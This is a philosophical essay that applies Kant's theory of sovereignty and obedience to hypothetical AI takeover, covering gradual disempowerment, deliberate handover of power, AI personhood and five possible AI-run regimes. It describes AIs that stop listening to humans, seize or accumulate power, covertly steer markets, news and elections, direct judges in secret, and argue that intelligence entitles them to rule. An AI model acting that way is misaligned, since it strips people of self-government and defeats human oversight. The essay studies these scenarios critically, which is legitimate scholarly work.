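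Kant's explanation of how sovereignty was lost in France only partly fits a government that hands its budget to an AI system. Suppose Anna's parliament did this. Whoever decides what the army and the courts may spend can influence almost everything else the state does, so the AI's power over money could spread to the rest of government, as Kant thought such power had in France. But in the notes that Maliks cites, Kant's more specific reason is that the deputies were to guarantee the debt with their own property, so they had to be able to dispose of it as sovereigns. That reason wouldn't apply to an AI that draws up a budget, because it would not be guaranteeing any debt.

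Parliament keeps its authority as long as it can take back the task it has given to an AI. An AI that parliament can dismiss is in much the same position as Kant's executive ruler. The case becomes difficult when parliament still has the right to dismiss the AI but can no longer run the country without it.

In a 2023 comment that Kulveit quotes, Matthew Barnett, a founder of the labour-automation company Mechanize, described a scenario in which AI and robots go from producing a tenth of economic output to nearly all of it within one to ten years. Humans retire and give AI systems the real power while keeping "nominal titles". The systems serve them at first, but their values slowly change, and eventually they stop listening. No AI has to deceive anyone for this to happen. Bales adds that many systems with modest goals might together disenfranchise humanity without any of them aiming to.

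Kant says that a government is still a despotism if deputies only appear to limit it (6:319–320). So he could agree that the ministers in Anna's country no longer govern, even if they keep their offices and titles.

It doesn't follow that the AI systems have become sovereign. Kant says that power originally resides in the people (6:341), and in France it passed to them. In the drift case it moves away from them, and nothing in his account of 1789 explains how that could give the AI systems a title to rule. His paragraph on revolution doesn't explain it either, because it requires a new constitution, and after twenty years of drift the old one may still be in force, word for word.

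### Handing over power on purpose

A vote to hand over power would at least give the change a definite date. Kant says that a sovereign must be able to reform a constitution that conflicts with the original contract, but may not change the form of state as it pleases. Aristocrats, for example, may not simply agree to submit to a single ruler. Even a change to democracy could wrong the people, because they might detest it (6:340). So Anna's parliament could not make an AI the lawgiver by an ordinary statute.

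A referendum would be better, but it conflicts with Kant's claim that the right of supreme legislation is "the most personal of all Rights" and that nobody can give it away. Whoever holds it may make decisions for the people through the people's collective will, but may not dispose of that will itself (6:342). The people could let an AI administer their laws and dismiss it later. If they irrevocably gave it the power to make all future laws, Kant would presumably treat the grant as void, whether or not an AI could hold such an office.

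Some writers favour a handover if the AI is good enough. In replies to readers of its newsletter, an essayist published by Forethought, a research organisation, supports handing decisions to AIs, but only with guarantees that they are smart, reflective and virtuous. One reader adds that most people already have almost no political power yet still run their own lives, and that they might be freer under a benevolent emperor than they are now.

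Kant knew this argument in its older form, that monarchy is the best constitution if the monarch is good. He calls it a tautology, since it means only that the best constitution is the one that makes its ruler the best ruler (6:339). His objection is a little unfair to the essay, which requires the guarantees to be in place first. But he identifies the hard part, which is that a constitution has to provide for a ruler who stops being good.

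Another of Forethought's readers objects that companies and states can rewrite an AI's mind. They could make it virtuous, wait until the public trusted it with every institution, and then use their access to take control. The author answers that AIs under such control would presumably not be virtuous, but this does not address what happens after the handover. In that case, the public would appear to have given power to an AI, but the humans who could rewrite it would have seized that power.

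### Are lawful gains harmless?

Barnett thinks how AI systems gain power matters more than whether they do. Kulveit had cited the 2023 scenario as evidence that Barnett once thought human disempowerment would be very bad and later came to welcome it. Barnett replied in the same thread that he had chosen his words poorly. He objected mainly to AIs that "suddenly seize power through unlawful or violent means". He had far fewer objections to AIs that obtain legal rights and gain power gradually through voluntary trade, and he expects a peaceful transfer to be morally good or at least neutral.

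Barnett (2025), in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, also questions the common assumption that preventing human disempowerment should be the primary goal. When Kulveit (2025) warned in *Gradual Disempowerment* of existential risks from incremental AI development, Barnett replied that the aristocracy lost influence because of the industrial revolution, and that people don't generally regard that as a bad thing.

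A reader of the thread asked Barnett about a case in which AIs break no laws but buy up farmland for other uses, and within months or years many people cannot provide for themselves. Barnett agreed that it would be bad if many people became destitute and died, but he thought it unlikely. He argued that automation would create so much wealth that humans could live on welfare, charity, family support, investments, or jobs in which customers prefer a human, such as childcare.

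His critic answered that more than nine in ten people might then depend on welfare or charity, with no bargaining power to protect either. Another commenter worried that AIs might fairly outcompete humans until they owned everything, including all water rights. These replies are strong because Barnett's abundance would mean that someone could afford to feed people, but would not by itself oblige anyone to do so.

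In *Give AIs a stake in the future*, Dwarkesh accepts that humans will be unable to compete with AIs, and says their whole stake in the future therefore depends on today's laws and property rights surviving. He wants AIs to benefit from those laws so that they have a reason to keep them. Guive similarly argues that if AIs expropriated idle human owners, their own property would be less secure. But property law has often protected some owners while excluding others, so AIs might find a rule that protected only AI owners.

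Kant's theory supports Barnett on single transactions. If an AI with legal standing buys Anna's farm without force or fraud, it does not wrong her, even if she regrets the sale. The theory gives less support to the overall result of many such transactions. Kant allows the state to tax the wealthy to maintain people who cannot meet their most basic needs (6:326), so a government could tax wealthy AIs for this purpose.

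The more serious problem is political. Kant thinks that denying the vote to people who depend on others for their living is compatible with their freedom only if the laws let them work their way up to full citizenship (6:314–315). The exclusion is hard to defend, but an AI takeover could fail even the condition he attaches to it. In an economy where human work earned almost nothing, a servant or a childminder could not save enough to become independent, however hard she tried. Even if the AIs had bought every field and factory lawfully, the laws that kept her dependent would be unjust by Kant's standard. Her position also differs from that of Barnett's aristocrats, who lost their privileges but could still be citizens like everyone else.

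## Could an AI be a sovereign or head of state in Kant's sense?

Suppose an AI has gained power in Anna's republic and now makes the laws, commands the police and decides lawsuits. For Kant, a head of state has to represent the sovereign and make the sovereign's authority effective (6:338). An AI that controlled the police could certainly make its laws effective, but it is much less clear that it could represent anybody.

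Kant defines a person as a subject to whom we can impute actions, and a thing as something to which we cannot (6:223). To impute an action to someone is to judge that they are its author, or free cause, and that the action falls under a law (6:227). A roof tile that blows off in a storm may injure someone as badly as one that a roofer throws, but only the roofer can be guilty.

Kant distinguishes this moral personality, the freedom of a rational being under moral laws, from psychological personality, the ability to be conscious of oneself as the same being at different times. An AI would therefore not become a person merely by remembering its past or having experiences. Being made of silicon would not prevent it from being a person, either.

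Legislation cannot settle whether an AI could be a sovereign or head of state in Kant's sense. Chesterman (2026) argues in *From Slaves to Synths?* that most legal systems could already grant AI systems legal personality, though none should do so at present. States have granted it to corporations, to temples in India and to a river in New Zealand. An AI in power could declare itself a legal person, but the decree would have force only if the AI already had the authority to issue it.

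### If the AI is a thing

A thing has no will of its own, so it cannot represent the will of a people. Its rule might then be a natural force, like the flood that moved the stream into Anna's field. She lost thirty paces of land, but the flood did not wrong her. If a machine that is only a thing orders her off the strip, she may have to leave to stay safe, but she has no more duty to obey it than to obey the flood, and nobody would wrong the machine by switching it off.

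The comparison is imperfect because a machine, unlike a flood, might publish rules and hear both sides of a dispute, and Anna and Bernd might find its rulings useful. People can also give a mechanical procedure authority over a dispute. If two farmers agree to draw lots for a strip of land, the result binds them because they agreed to it, although the lots have no will. But under an AI takeover, humans can no longer decide whether to keep using the procedure.

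Often people, such as colonels, will be able to change the AI's instructions, and then it is only their tool. Chesterman warns that engineers could build autonomy into a system and then disclaim control of it. On Kant's theory, doing so would not change who rules.

If an AI's makers have died or lost control of it, nobody is left who could be sovereign. The machine may go on applying the old laws, but nobody could make new ones or reform the constitution, which would be a serious defect for Kant.

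Kant says that in the only lasting constitution, the law itself is sovereign and no longer depends on a particular person (6:341). He adds that every true republic is a representative system, in which united citizens protect their rights through deputies. He therefore wants the people to replace the particular ruler. A legal code that ran itself would not achieve this, even if it depended on no particular person, because it would replace the people as well as the ruler.

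### Can an automated decision be a public act?

A parliament does not have a mind either. It acts through rules about voting and quorums, yet Kant calls the three powers of the state "moral persons" (6:316) and allows that a court can be a collective person (6:227). If a procedure can give an assembly a will, perhaps software could have one in the same way.

Chesterman replies that corporations are groups of people, and that we can trace a corporation's decisions to human agents and shareholders. AI systems are artefacts, and even their makers may be unable to explain what the systems do. The Indian temples and the New Zealand river are not groups of people, but they need people to speak for them in court.

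Having human members does not make an organisation public. The East India Company had shareholders, directors and rules of procedure, and Dorfman and Harel note in *Reclaiming the Public* that it assumed rights of sovereignty, but it was still a private company ruling other people. For Kant, a procedure produces public law only if it expresses the general united will.

Dorfman and Harel distinguish institutions that act *for* us, as a competent trustee can, from institutions that act *in our name*. An institution acts in our name only if its decisions reflect our perspectives and we can be held responsible for them. Dorfman and Harel present their theory as an alternative to Kantian accounts, but they agree with Kant that good results do not make an institution public. If efficiency and loyalty were all that mattered, they argue, there would be no reason in principle to prefer a government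 to a private firm or an AI that did the job better.

*Why Not Artificial Intelligence?* (2024) concludes that decisions made by AI algorithms cannot count as public decisions. It argues that a public decision must be transparent and open to participation and challenge, and that algorithms often fail these conditions for structural reasons. "Often" leaves room for exceptions, however. If an official explains an automated tax assessment to a taxpayer and a human court hears her appeal, the process may satisfy all three conditions. After an AI takeover, the conditions would be much harder to satisfy, because the system that made the assessment might also decide her appeal.

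Frost (2024), in *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making*, starts from a republican idea of freedom as non-domination. Officials learn what the public wants partly by arguing with one another and with elected representatives, and much of what they know is practical knowledge they could not write down. Frost thinks machine learning fits badly with this kind of knowledge, and would even if engineers removed bias and made the models easier to understand. This is a reason to keep humans in public administration, but it does not show that a legislature could never adopt a machine's proposal as its own.

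Slater (2025) argues that a community can authorise such decisions, perhaps by a vote, without losing its autonomy, as long as someone can explain them to the community. Kant could accept this for particular laws. He compares the three powers of the state to a practical syllogism, in which the legislature supplies the general rule, the executive the command that applies it, and the judge the conclusion for the case (6:313). If parliament votes for a boundary law that an AI drafted, the general rule comes from parliament, just as it would if a civil servant had drafted it. A vote could not authorise in advance every law the AI might write, because the people cannot give away their right to legislate.

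### Can a machine be a Kantian agent?

These difficulties would look different if the AI were a person. In 2006, Thomas Powers thought Kant's ethics was a promising basis for moral machines because it produces rules, which computers can mostly process. He added that machines would not have weakness of will, because a machine that had worked out what it ought to do would do it automatically.

Manna and Nath (2021) treat this advantage as an objection in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. For Kant, impulses determine what animals do, while a holy will necessarily agrees with the moral law. Humans are in between because they can either follow reason or act against it, and "ought" makes sense only for beings in this position. A machine whose output followed automatically from its rules would have no such choice.

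Manna and Nath also compare AI to Kant's shopkeeper, who charges inexperienced customers a fair price because it is good for business. He acts in conformity with duty but not from duty. They argue that a machine likewise carries out instructions that programmers chose to please its users. This comparison matters less for politics than for ethics because Right disregards motives. The shopkeeper has respected his customers' rights even if his honesty has no moral worth. But if machines cannot choose at all, that affects Right too, because we could not impute their actions to them.

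Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian Deontology for AI*, agrees that AI lacks Kantian autonomy, because its programming and data determine what it does. If banking software overpays a customer, the error has moral consequences, but nobody thinks the software behaved immorally. Sanwoolu still believes developers could align AI with the universal-law version of the categorical imperative. People need practical judgement to notice which facts are morally relevant, and Sanwoolu argues that transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, can do something functionally equivalent.

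Two more proposals aim at moral conduct. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) turns the universal-law formula into a formal logic that evaluates an action together with its purpose. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) grants that language models lack Kantian autonomy and asks them to show "functional autonomy", the practical ability to handle complex moral tasks without constant human oversight. If these projects succeeded, an AI ruler might make better laws, but that would not show that it was a person. A system could test maxims correctly and still be no more responsible for the results than the banking software is.

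In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) says that responsibility requires an agent who owns its actions as commitments. A language model picks its words partly at random from a range of likely continuations. Keshet argues that this variation is not choice, and that the meaning of the output is derived rather than the model's own. If this is right, a model that announced a new land law would not be committing itself to anything, so it would be odd to call it a lawgiver.

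The arguments from programming are weaker than they look, at least on Kant's terms. Kant thinks every human action, considered as an event in the world, has natural causes. We cannot observe freedom, and we know our own only through the moral law. Showing that training and data caused an AI's decision therefore does not distinguish the AI from Anna, whose upbringing and brain caused her decision. The same reply applies to Keshet's claim that a probabilistic mapping from inputs to outputs fully describes how the model works, but it does not answer the demand for commitment.

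A model that talks fluently about duty has learned to do so from human writing, so its words are poor evidence that it recognises any duties. We can use Kant's theory to work out what would follow if an AI were a person, but we can't use it to find out whether an AI is one, because Kant provides no test for detecting freedom in an unfamiliar kind of being.

### Artificial persons as fellow citizens

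Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, try to avoid the metaphysical question by using John Rawls's political conception of the person. On this conception, anyone counts as a full and equal member of society if they have two moral powers, the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue a conception of a good life. They argue that neither power requires sentience, so an AI that felt nothing could in principle have both.

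They do not think current systems have these powers or that future ones will develop them on their own. Developers would probably have to design them in deliberately. The powers also have to persist over time, so a copy of a model that runs for a few minutes could conceivably be sentient without being a person.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar consider four responses to this possibility. We could add sentience to Rawls's conception, abandon it, give artificial persons the same rights and responsibilities as humans, or accept them as persons and rethink what we would owe one another. They tentatively favour the last, because artificial persons would differ from us in what makes them the same individual over time, what they need to continue existing, and why they cooperate.

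Although Rawls's conception differs from Kant's in that it does not depend on a theory of free will, the proposal helps to separate being a person from being a ruler. An artificial person would have a claim to equal membership in society, but membership does not include a right to govern the other members. In Kant's terms, the general united will includes everyone whom the law binds, so it would now have to include the AI. Neither humans nor artificial persons could rightfully make laws for the other from their own point of view alone.

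### Why intelligence gives no title to rule

Now suppose the AI is a rational being and wiser than any human. Kant's moral law would apply to it, because he holds that the law binds all rational beings, of which humans are one example. The AI would have duties and a claim to freedom. It might argue that it should govern because it would govern better.

Kant came close to considering this argument in a footnote to *Perpetual Peace*, where he imagines the most exalted being in the world apart from God, "a great Aeon" (a Gnostic name for a higher spiritual being). He sees no reason why, if he and the Aeon each do their duty in their own positions, he should have only a duty to obey and the Aeon a right to command (8:350). He exempts only God from this equality, because God is the only being to whom the concept of duty does not apply.

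Greater intelligence could not settle some of the choices a lawgiver makes. An AI might predict the course of Anna's stream for the next fifty years and how every possible boundary would affect the harvest. But a whole people could agree to a law that boundaries move with the stream, or to a law that they stay fixed. Even after the AI had told everyone the consequences, someone would still have to decide for all of them, and knowing more would not give the AI the right to do so.

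Other political questions do have better and worse answers. The AI might notice that a proposed war tax secretly exempts a group of rich landowners. If parliament had missed this, it would have a good reason to listen to the AI. But the AI's judgement, even if correct, would still be private, like Bernd's better argument about the stream, which did not entitle him to fence off the strip.

Kant says that the people, who pay for officials, must want them to be fully competent. Since competence takes long preparation, he argues, the sovereign may not dismiss officials at will (6:328). Ability is therefore a reason to appoint an AI to an office, if an AI can hold one, but someone must already have the authority to appoint it.

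In *Kantian democracy and public administration*, the political theorist Anna Stilz objects that Chiara Cordelli's Kantian account of legitimacy leaves too much room for rule by "epistocrats", people who are better than others at working out what justice demands. A similar worry applies to Kant, who thought an unelected king could represent the people by legislating from their point of view. If an AI did this more reliably than any king, it is not obvious why the AI would be a worse representative.

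If an AI claimed authority because of its intelligence, Kant would have to answer that a king's authority does not depend on his ability to rule. A foolish king still has authority over a wise subject. This answer defeats the AI's argument, but it also means that an AI that already held power could claim authority on the same ground as the king, namely that it occupies the place of the public authority.

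The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave ability a much larger role. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that someone normally has authority over you if following their directives would help you act on the reasons you already have better than you would by trying on your own. Suppose Anna wants to keep her well clean, and an AI knows far more than she does about which pesticides reach the groundwater. On Raz's view, the AI could have authority over her choice of pesticides, but perhaps not over that of her neighbour, who is a chemist. It would have no authority over whom she marries, because Raz makes an exception for matters where deciding for yourself is more important than deciding correctly.

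An AI that outperformed humans in most areas of public life could gain very wide authority in this way without anyone voting for it. But if it were only a thing, it might fail another of Raz's requirements, because he thought a directive must at least be presented as someone's view of what people should do.

Raz and Kant disagree because Raz is concerned with how well Anna responds to her own reasons, whereas Kant is concerned with whether one party's choice may bind another. Raz's account explains why she should take a pharmacist's advice, but it explains less convincingly why the pharmacist may fine her for ignoring it. Governments enforce their decisions, so Kant's question is hard to avoid. *Legitimate power, illegitimate automation*, a 2024 paper on automated decisions, finds a related confusion among theorists in its field, who often treat a system's accuracy, expertise or efficiency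 as if it showed that the people in control were entitled to use it.

### A ruler with rights but no duties

An AI ruler might be one that nobody could sue, dismiss or switch off. Kant's table of the possible relations of right between humans and other beings (6:241) helps to show what such a ruler would be. The last column, which is not Kant's, applies his categories to AI.

| The other being has | Kant's view | A corresponding AI |
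| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither rights nor duties | No relation of right exists, because irrational beings can neither bind us nor be bound by us. | An AI that is only a thing |
| Both rights and duties | This relation exists, between human beings. | A rational AI with equal standing |
| Duties but no rights | No such relation exists, because these would be humans without personality, serfs or slaves. | A rational AI that humans treat as property |
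| Rights but no duties | Philosophy can identify no such relation, because God is not an object of possible experience. | The position an all-powerful AI might claim |

An AI ruler could not take the position that Kant reserves for God. It would be an object of experience, running in data centres and using electricity. Duty does not apply to God because his will is holy, not because he is powerful. In a passage from the *Groundwork* that Manna and Nath quote, Kant says that "ought" is out of place for a holy will because such a will already necessarily agrees with the law. An AI that could do wrong would have duties even if nobody could make it fulfil them.

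Kant says something similar about human rulers, however. The sovereign has only rights against the subject and no duties that the subject can enforce (6:319). But in *Theory and Practice*, Kant says that the people have inalienable rights against the head of state, although they may not use force to defend them. He calls Hobbes's view that a head of state can do citizens no injustice "appalling" unless it means only that they may not use force against him (8:303–304). A human sovereign therefore has both rights and duties, like everyone else, but his office protects him from coercion.

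An AI could say the same of itself, but it would be protected in a different way. The law forbids subjects to coerce a king, but he is still physically vulnerable. He needs soldiers and tax collectors, who may refuse an order to do something evil, and eventually he dies. An AI with robot soldiers might not need anyone's cooperation and might never leave office. Kant describes strict right as the possibility of mutual coercion that is consistent with everyone's freedom (6:232). The law prevents Anna from using force against a king, but she might be unable to coerce such an AI whatever the law said. Kant does not explain whether a relation of strict right could then exist between them.

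### Does anyone have to be sovereign?

Finally, the AI might argue that it is sovereign because Kant thinks some determinate person or body must hold the supreme power, and after a takeover the AI may be the only candidate. Demiray (2021), in *The Incongruity Between Kant’s Republicanism and His Conception of Sovereignty*, rejects the assumption behind this argument.

Demiray finds that Kant's demand for a determinate sovereign conflicts with his republicanism. Kant says legislative authority can belong only to the united will of the people, but also that an autocrat *is* the sovereign rather than merely representing it (6:339). He says the subjects of a republic are also its citizens, yet he allows that a state can be governed in a republican way even if one person rules and everyone else is only a subject. He also holds that reform may change the executive but not the legislative authority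 (6:322), which seems to let an autocrat stay in place for as long as he likes.

Demiray's solution, which develops a suggestion of Hannah Arendt's, is to treat Kant's three forms of sovereignty (autocracy, aristocracy and democracy) as forms of despotism. In a republic, no person or office would be sovereign. Supreme power would belong to the legal order as a whole, and each institution would have only the powers the constitution gave it.

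A defender of Kant could reply that the law has to determine exactly what belongs to each person (6:233), which requires someone to have the last word. Demiray agrees that disputes need final decisions but denies that the same body must make all of them. Federal states divide even the power to legislate. This argument is convincing for ordinary disputes, since a court can have the last word on Anna's boundary while parliament has it on her taxes. It is less clear what happens when the court and parliament disagree about where their own powers end, the kind of conflict that led Kant to demand a single supreme authority.

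Demiray's view departs from what Kant wrote, but if a republic has no place for a supreme ruler, the AI cannot argue that somebody must fill it. At most, the AI could hold limited powers under a constitution, checked by other institutions. Copies of the AI in the legislature, police and courts would not obviously provide that check. If the copies shared the same training and aims, Anna might lose her appeal for the same reason that the legislature had passed a bad law.

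## Would humans owe obedience to a regime that an AI had established?

Humans might owe obedience to an AI-founded regime, but only if three things were true. The old civil condition must have ended, so that no human government still settles disputes in the territory. The new order must itself be a civil condition, with public laws and courts. And whoever fills its offices must be capable of holding them.

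These conditions follow from what Kant says about human governments, though he doesn't list them himself. He requires the revolution to have succeeded, he assumes in his reply to Bouterwek that the people live under laws, and in his theory a head of state has to represent a will. Humans would owe the AI's regime obedience only if all three conditions held, and in that case the unlawful takeover would not release them from it.

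Interpreters who think supreme power is enough would keep the first condition and drop the second. They would also have little reason to keep the third, because they ask only whether the ruler's orders take effect. Those who require a civil condition keep all three, though they disagree about how strict the second should be. Westphal's reading makes the second condition stricter for full authority, requiring the laws to be compatible with the categorical imperative. His weaker, moral-pragmatic ground for obedience might not need the third condition, because a machine that reliably fined thieves could restrain people's worse inclinations whether or not it was a person.

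Suppose AI systems have taken power in Anna's republic and the president's government is gone. The table lists the likely verdicts on five regimes that might follow.

| Regime | If supreme power is enough | If a state must be a civil condition | On Westphal's reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An AI installs human officials under public law | Obey | Obey, if the officials really decide | Obey, though full authority depends on the laws |
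| An AI makes general laws, with courts and free criticism | Obey | Obey only if an AI can hold office | Probably obey, on the moral-pragmatic ground |
| A benevolent AI directs people's lives for their happiness | Obey | Obey if property, contracts and courts survive | Doubtful |
| An AI steers behaviour without issuing laws | Nothing to obey, but perhaps a duty not to overthrow it | No duty to the AI | Probably no duty |
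| An AI enslaves or kills | Do not resist | No duty, and people may resist | No duty |

### Human officials whom an AI has chosen

Suppose the AI appoints a president and judges from among the citizens, restores the old property law, lets newspapers print what they like, and then only runs the power stations. Anna has courts that follow published rules, and humans hold every office. On all three readings, she must obey, just as the officer in Lyon had to obey the Republic under Kant's doctrine. She may object that the AI had no right to choose a president, but the same was true of the colonels who chose a government.

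Anna's duty is less clear if the officials depend on the AI. Kant describes deputies who ought to guard the people's freedom but do what the government wants, because they hope the minister will find them and their families posts in the army, the navy and the civil service (6:319–320). Her members of parliament might similarly depend on the AI for scarce medicines or for their children's jobs. Kant calls such a government a disguised despotism, but he doesn't say that its subjects may stop obeying it.

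Secret instructions to judges would be worse. If the AI calls a judge before a hearing and tells her to rule for Bernd, ownership of the strip no longer depends on the published law. One such call is corruption, which happens in real states. If the judges waited for a call in every case, they would only be announcing the AI's decisions, and the AI would be ruling directly. Anna might find this hard to detect, because the judges could write opinions that made each decision look like it followed from the law.

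### An AI that governs by law

In the second regime the AI makes the laws itself. It publishes them, courts apply them to everyone, and anyone may criticise them. This regime would meet all four conditions of the test of statehood. On the civil-condition reading, the remaining question is whether an AI can hold office.

If the AI is a person in Kant's sense, it is like an unelected king. Humans would have to obey it, but they would have many grounds for complaint. Kant says that neither the lawgiver nor the executive should act as judge, and that the people should judge one another through representatives they choose, such as a jury (6:317). An AI lawgiver that staffed the courts with copies of itself would violate this.

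Kant also says that subjects must be able to reach any rank that their talent, industry and luck can earn, and that hereditary privileges must not block them (8:292). By this standard, a law that barred humans from becoming judges would be unjust, but a qualifying examination that humans were free to take and always failed might not be, because Kant accepts inequalities that come from a person's own lack of ability.

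If the AI is only a thing, there is no lawgiver to obey. Anna and Bernd might still find its land register useful and promise each other to respect it. They would then owe compliance to each other, like farmers who agree to draw lots, but people who had not promised would owe none. Anna and Bernd would also have a duty to help set up a public authority, whose parliament could adopt the AI's whole legal code on its first day.

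Anna will probably not know whether the AI is a person, and Kant says nothing about how to act under this kind of doubt. She could compare the possible mistakes. If she pays a fair tax to a mere thing, she loses some money but wrongs nobody. If she defies a real public authority, she does what Kant considers wrong in the highest degree. This comparison gives her a reason to comply with laws that a whole people could agree to, but not a decisive one, because her compliance might help entrench a regime that has no authority and make it harder for humans to found one that does.

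### A kind master

The third AI aims to make people happy and is good at it. It tells Anna to give up farming and teach music, which she turns out to love, and it also chooses her friends and her bedtime.

Kant calls this paternal government and considers it the worst despotism (8:290–291, 6:316–317). Its subjects have to wait passively for the ruler to decide how they ought to be happy, and only his kindness makes him want them to be happy at all. Patriotic government, by contrast, may treat subjects as members of a family but also treats them as citizens, under laws that recognise their independence. The philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte, a younger contemporary of Kant, more bluntly told a prince that people expect happiness from God and expect their prince only to protect their rights, so he should be just rather than kind (quoted in Maliks, *Kant y la Revolución Francesa*, 2023).

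The AI could reply that Kant allows some laws that promote prosperity. For example, he says a government may restrict imports so that its people can earn a living, because a poor country may be unable to defend itself or hold together (8:298–299). But he allows such laws as a way of preserving the commonwealth, and he denies that they may aim to make people happy against their will. Anna's music lessons do not help the country defend itself.

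Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, reaches a similar conclusion from republicanism, a tradition that defines freedom as the absence of domination. He begins with a remark that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made in 1970 about computers that had gained control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Many people who worry about superintelligent AI try to make it friendly, but Sparrow objects that the pets of kind owners are still pets. He uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition, on which one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. An owner therefore dominates a pet even if he never interferes with it. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the more powerful party to respect the other's interests as the other understands them.

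Sparrow considers two ways humans might remain free under a friendly AI. The AI might ask them what they want and then do it, like an executive serving a legislature. But if it stopped listening, humans could not make it start again. Alternatively, its makers might guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone. Sparrow answers that it would still be able to harm people if it wanted to, so they would be free only if it *could not* act against their interests. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Fixing its motives would also be risky, because its idea of human interests might differ from ours and the AI would never revise that idea.

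Kant has good reason to agree with Sparrow that benevolence is not enough, since his argument for the state applies even to well-meaning neighbours. But Sparrow also says that the ultimate check on governments is citizens' ability to overthrow them, and Kant denies that they may ever do so. If that check is essential, Sparrow's argument would make Kant's own sovereign a master. Pettit similarly complains that Kant has no concept of citizens who contest what their government does, though Maliks disputes this.

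Kant could answer that a lawful king's subjects differ from pets because they depend on general rules that also bind their neighbours, whereas a pet depends on whatever its owner decides that day. This answer would not defend an AI that made decisions for people individually, such as when a particular person should go to bed.

Kant's attack on paternal government does not imply that Anna may rebel. His ban on resistance comes a few pages later and makes no exception for such a government. He describes how the two sides provoke each other. A sovereign who wants to make the people happy in his own way becomes a despot, and people who insist on pursuing happiness in their own way become rebels (8:302). So if supreme power is enough to make a regime a state, Anna has to obey and teach music.

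If a state must be a civil condition, Anna's duty to obey depends on which institutions the AI has kept. In the distinction between despotism and barbarism that Bertram takes from Ripstein, a despotism still protects people's property and personal security. If Anna can own things, make contracts and sue Bernd under published laws, she lives under a despotism and must obey it. But the AI might instead settle every question by working out what would make the people involved happiest. It could then give the strip of land to Anna on Monday and to Bernd on Friday, as the colonels' officer did, though for kinder reasons. Nobody would own anything, and the regime would lack the private property that Grgić counts among the essential elements of right. On this reading, the regime would be barbarism even if everyone living under it were content.

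The philosopher Christine Korsgaard, whom Maliks cites, has argued that benevolent resistance is itself paternalistic, because the rebel imposes a private view on everyone else in the state. Anna would have to take this objection seriously if her neighbours liked their new lives. But it loses its force if there is no state. The objection applies equally to an AI that overthrew a government for people's own good.

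Westphal's moral-pragmatic ground for obedience might fail under this regime. If an AI made all of Anna's choices, she would have few opportunities to resist her bad inclinations, so her character might not improve.

### Steering without commands

The fourth AI adjusts prices, job offers and the news people see, but gives no orders. Anna and Bernd never go to court over the strip, because on the morning Bernd plans to sue, someone makes him a very good offer for his land.

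People can have a duty to obey only if there is a law or command to obey, and here there is neither. Someone who thinks supreme power is enough could still say that people must not try to overthrow the AI. On the civil-condition reading, the regime fails because it has no public laws or courts. But it also fits Kant's description of barbarism poorly, because barbarism is rule by force and this AI may never use any. The regime seems to fit none of Kant's four political conditions, though it does make people subject to another's choice, even if they never notice.

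At the end of his discussion of political right in *Theory and Practice*, Kant considers the similar idea that people are too unruly for a government to treat them as their rights demand, so a supreme power should control them purely by expediency. He answers that if the ruler appeals only to force and not to right, "the people may themselves resort to force" (8:306). This is probably a warning rather than a permission, since he adds that every constitution would then become insecure. Either way, he does not think skilful management creates a duty to submit to it.

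The old parliament and courts might also survive alongside the AI's steering. Their laws would still bind Anna, and parliament would have to regulate the AI. As Varden explains, liberal republican interpreters of Kant think a state must regulate the systems people depend on, such as the economy and money, so that everyone is treated as free and equal within them. But if the AI also steered elections and votes in parliament, the human officials might decide very little.

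### Slavery and killing

An AI that forces people to work in mines, or hunts them down, has not founded a civil condition. Kant says a person can lose his status as his own master only by committing a crime, never by contract or military conquest. Nobody may be kept like a domestic animal, even if the owner promises not to maim or kill him (8:293). An AI that fed its slaves well would therefore have no better claim to their obedience than one that did not. Erhard, quoted by Maliks, wrote that whatever contradicts reason cannot be law for human beings and is only a fool's talk or a robber's threat.

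If Kant is read as saying that supreme power is enough to make a state, the slaves would have to submit to any AI that had won. His exception for immoral commands would allow them to refuse to help with the killing, but not to use force to escape. This is a strong reason to reject that reading. It is also hard to say what the AI's victims would be supposed to obey if its only aim for them were their deaths.

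The claim in *Kant, the State, and Revolution* that people *must not* obey such regimes seems harsh on a miner who digs because a robot is pointing a gun at him. Varden says, in discussing self-defence against rape, that a victim may fight back, but that one who freezes, or who judges that fighting would be more dangerous, has not failed morally. The same seems true of the miner, but this reasoning would not excuse an overseer who volunteered to run the mine.

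An AI might also enslave one tenth of the population and govern everyone else by law. Varden, who doubts that such cases have a simple yes or no answer, asks why women should have had to obey states that barred them from owning property and did not protect them from rape in marriage. The enslaved tenth could ask the same question, and on the civil-condition reading they would owe the AI nothing. Everyone else would be in roughly the position of Bertram's white New Yorker before the Civil War, a case that none of the interpreters fully resolves.

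### What the duty would contain

Any duty to obey concerns what people do. Anna must obey the regime's laws, pay its taxes, appear before its courts and take no part in plots to overthrow it, but she need not approve of the takeover. Kant called successful revolutions unlawful, so she may tell her pupils that the AI seized power by a crime. An AI might detect disloyal feelings better than any king, but it would have no right to punish them, because Kant's concept of Right covers only outward conduct.

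She must also refuse immoral commands, such as an order to forge deeds so that the AI could evict the hill farmers.

Kant's theory also limits what the AI may demand in war. Kant argues that citizens must consent, through their representatives, to each declaration of war (6:345–346). An AI that had abolished every human assembly could not get this consent, so it would have no right to conscript Anna. If it conscripted her anyway, she could only complain, because Kant says that subjects may not actively resist a ruler who recruits soldiers unfairly (6:319).

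### Complaint, refusal, emigration and reform

Kant defends freedom of the pen partly because rulers make mistakes. Subjects who may not resist must be able to assume that their ruler means well, so they have to attribute his injustices to error or ignorance. A ruler who silences them loses information he would want to act on, and anyone who supposes that he cannot err treats him as divinely inspired (8:304).

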